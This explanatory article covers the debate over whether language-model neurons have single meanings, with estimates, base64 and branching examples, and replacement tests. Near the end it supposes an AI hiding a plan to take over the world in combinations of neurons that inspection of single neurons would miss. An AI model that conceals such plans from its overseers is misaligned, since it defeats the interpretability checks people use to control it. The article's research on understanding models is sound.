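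His other estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion weights. Roughly 90% of its neuron *poles* had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two numbers from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

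activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

If the gate is 4, SiLU gives 3.9, so the activation is 7.9 when the up value is 2 and −7.9 when it is −2. If the gate is −4, SiLU gives only −0.07, so the activation is close to zero for either up value. The model then multiplies the activation by the neuron's fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Strong positive and strong negative activations therefore change the residual stream in opposite directions, and different texts can cause them.

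Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that is strongly positive on legal terms and strongly negative on recipes would count as two poles that each represent one topic, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 10% of poles fail the test independently of one another, 19% of neurons have at least one pole that fails. Neurons in GPT-2 XL barely go below zero, so they effectively have one pole each, and the 70% is a share of neurons while the 90% is a share of poles.

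Both figures also depend on how weak an activation the judge counts. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata's tool had listed some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated functions. Often, the neuron was responding to signs that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. He describes the percentages as a rough guide, and included them because early readers felt lost without a number.

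### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, his term for a neuron starting with one meaning and branching into related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself".

The term "diy" is linked to the fragments by its spelling and to home repairs by its meaning. Someone who saw only the neuron's top-activating text after training might find fragments of spelling next to a phrase about home repairs, and conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things. The connection is visible only in "diy", or in copies of the model saved during training.

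But if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because "diy" links them, a longer chain of such links could join almost any two concepts, even ones with nothing in common. Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

### A neuron for "pr" in three disguises

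*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Cammarata found a neuron in a leading language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs. But when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

The base64 part is surprising because the code hides the letters. Base64 takes three characters of text at a time and turns them into four characters of code, so the result for "pr" depends on where it falls in the group of three:

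| Position of "pr" in the group | What "pr" looks like in base64 |
| --- | --- |
| First and second characters | cHJ |
| Second and third characters | By |
| Third character and the first of the next group | wcm or wcn |

(This assumes that "pr" is lower case and followed by another lower-case letter.) A neuron that detects "pr" in all these positions has to respond to strings that look quite different, so a list of its top-activating tokens would look like noise to anyone who didn't decode them.

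Researchers can test this interpretation with base64 strings. In base64, "print" is "cHJpbnQ=" and "paint" is "cGFpbnQ=". If the label is right, the neuron should respond to the first string and not to the second. The Bengali is harder to check because a word often has several possible translations, and a translator who expects "pr" may choose "price" over "cost" without noticing. A fairer test would use translations by someone who didn't know what the neuron was supposed to detect.

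### Branching or superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, unrelated concepts share a neuron because the network has too few neurons to keep them apart. Cammarata thinks that this seldom or never happens in real networks, and that concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| Question | Branching | Superposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
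| Which concepts share a neuron? | Related ones, at least step by step | Unrelated ones that seldom occur together |
| Where does a new meaning start during training? | Next to an existing one | Anywhere |
| What happens in a smaller network? | Neurons cover broader concepts | Neurons hold more unrelated concepts |
| What happens if someone trains the network again? | Similar groupings return | Most groupings change |

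Cammarata tested the effect of size on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He trained versions with more modern designs across a 300-fold range of sizes. The larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, where the smaller ones had a single neuron covering many kinds. With the newer design and the original size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that poor design caused many of the unreadable neurons in that network, but weaker evidence about language models, whose neurons can respond to things much harder to recognise than a car.

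Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and others published an example from InceptionV1 in which a car neuron seemed to spread its information over a set of dog neurons. They took this as a way to store the car information for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

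Even if every neuron had one meaning, the residual stream would still have to represent many concepts in overlapping directions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write to a 1,600-dimensional stream, where at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other. Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream could therefore still be useful.

Retraining a language model would be a useful test of whether branching or superposition better explains a neuron's secondary meanings. A researcher could train the same model from two random starts, match neurons by their main meaning, and compare their secondary meanings. Branching is the better explanation if the neuron for "diy" has the secondary meaning "do it yourself" both times, and superposition is the better explanation if it has "do it yourself" once and Korean place names the other time.

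### Finding a theme in any list

The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same model, so only the changes in method and standard can explain the difference. The old standard was a numerical score for GPT-4's predictions, and the new one was a person's judgement that a neuron had one main meaning. For this reason, thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* to reading 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The move to Qwen3-32B also changed the model and introduced poles.

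Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives an invented example of a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. A willing reader can connect these items by noticing that Italy produces all of them. The article uses the example to illustrate Cammarata's idea that a model may group things differently from people. But the United States also produces all six, so the list alone can't establish what the neuron detects.

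The remedy is to write down the label before looking at new examples, and to include near misses among them. Cammarata's best-known reinterpretation meets this standard fairly well. An InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars had been a standard example of polysemanticity, but he argues that it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes lower its activation. The label "animals and vehicles" would not predict these results.

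Judges should also label lists from random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which lists come from single neurons, because people and models can find convincing themes in random features too. Bricken and colleagues used blind ratings to compare neurons with sparse features. A similar comparison of single neurons with random mixtures in a large model would show whether single neurons are easier to interpret.

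### Switching off weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, relies less on personal judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range. This supports Cammarata's decision to give strong activations more weight, at least for predicting ordinary text.

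Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the model drive each strong activation and which parts use it, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The method can still find mixtures, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

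- A second model used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. As with the feature for "stop" after "don't", a description that is much too broad could still do well against random text.
- They switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the method could undo at most 0.008 of that, the description would undo about 0.006.
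- They used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The replacement test is the most informative because it counts an error in the description only to the extent that it harms the model's predictions, whereas the 2023 score penalised every wrong activation, whether or not the model depended on it.

If a short passage can activate a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, as in the last result, a list of top-activating text doesn't cover the neuron's full range. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, that one reason for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

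### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), who are outside Goodfire, reached a similar conclusion by studying neurons' outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they used the J-lens to translate the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

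The text that activates a neuron and the neuron's effect on the model's output can suggest different concepts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on activating text didn't mention the name. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so a researcher who translated its output vector into words without reversing the sign would get the wrong list of words.

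"John" may not be a single concept, since the tool and the evangelist share only a name. The J-lens labels a vector with tokens, so two concepts that share a word can look like one. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that neurons rarely promote unrelated words together, but weaker evidence that each neuron stands for one concept.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though a list for any one neuron would show only part of it.

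By contrast, *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory LessWrong post, reports that most feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2 2B are polysemantic and active on much of the text, and that looking at their activations is usually uninformative. Its author calls the results highly experimental. They may also be compatible with Cammarata's account, because he expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and Gemma 2 2B is small.

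### Understanding part of a neuron's role

Nanda's main worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times article illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correctly labeling each neuron wouldn't reveal the plan, because it would be in the combination. Nanda calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

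If 3% of poles are not understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate, and a behaviour depends on 100 poles chosen at random, the chance that all of them are understood is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A few unexplained poles are tolerable when someone wants to know what a model associates with "hospital", but not when they want to rule out a hidden plan. Cammarata responds that each neuron people understand limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it, so the remaining neurons should get easier to explain as more are understood.

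Many uses don't require a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their activating text, their descriptions and their J-lens words, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as using trained methods.
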